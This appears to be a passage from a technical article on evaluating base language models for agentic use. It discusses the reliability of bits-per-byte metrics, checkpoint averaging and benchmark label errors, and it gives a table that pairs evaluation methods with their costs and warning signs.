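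BPB helped most on benchmarks where small models can hardly solve anything, and early checkpoints have the same problem on agent tasks. Averaging the last few checkpoints also helped a little, raising agreement on the 30-benchmark average from 69% to 71%. Using more questions didn't always help, since the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios ordered the datasets better than the full test did. Half of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, so a low ratio can be a sign of bad questions.

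These are strong reasons to prefer BPB for comparing datasets, but a serious limitation is that the researchers' definition uses the same score for small and large models. The 90% for mathematics therefore means only that BPB in small models predicts BPB in larger ones. It doesn't show that BPB predicts how many problems a larger model will solve, let alone how well that model will work as an agent after post-training, and none of the 30 benchmarks involves an agent.

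Nobody seems to have published this ratio for an agent test of base models. For ASAP, estimating the noise alone would take 20,000 runs, with 4,000 on each of five neighbouring checkpoints. A team could use fewer tasks, or first measure the noise with Decisive-Action BPB, which doesn't require an environment once the runs have been recorded.

### Matching the method to the decision

The right method depends on how the team will use the result. To compare datasets, the team must run the measure many times and detect small differences, so low cost and low noise matter most. The team chooses a base model only once, so it can fine-tune the finalists. Diagnosis requires examining the model's own actions, and a safety assessment requires estimating the strongest performance anyone could plausibly get from the weights.

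| Decision | Method | Cost | Distrust the result if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data mixture to train on | BPB of private code and of decisive actions from several agents, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints | Low: the model only reads text, though someone must collect the runs | the difference is under twice the noise between checkpoints, or disappears on runs from another agent |
| Which base model to build on | Replay to the decisive step, then identical fine-tuning for the finalists | Medium: about 4,700 completions per model for 98 tasks with 16 attempts of three steps, then training and 1,500 agent runs per finalist | the order changes with another set of tasks or fine-tuning data, or a model scores zero |
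| What the model does wrong as an agent | ASAP, with a reading of the logs | High: up to 120,000 completions and 4,000 environments per checkpoint | the same failure disappears when only the format changes, or the hints account for much of the score |
| How capable the model could become in other hands | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning if affordable, good tools and many attempts | Highest: training can require tens of thousands of agent runs before the test begins | the score is still rising with more training or attempts, or most failures are failures of interface |
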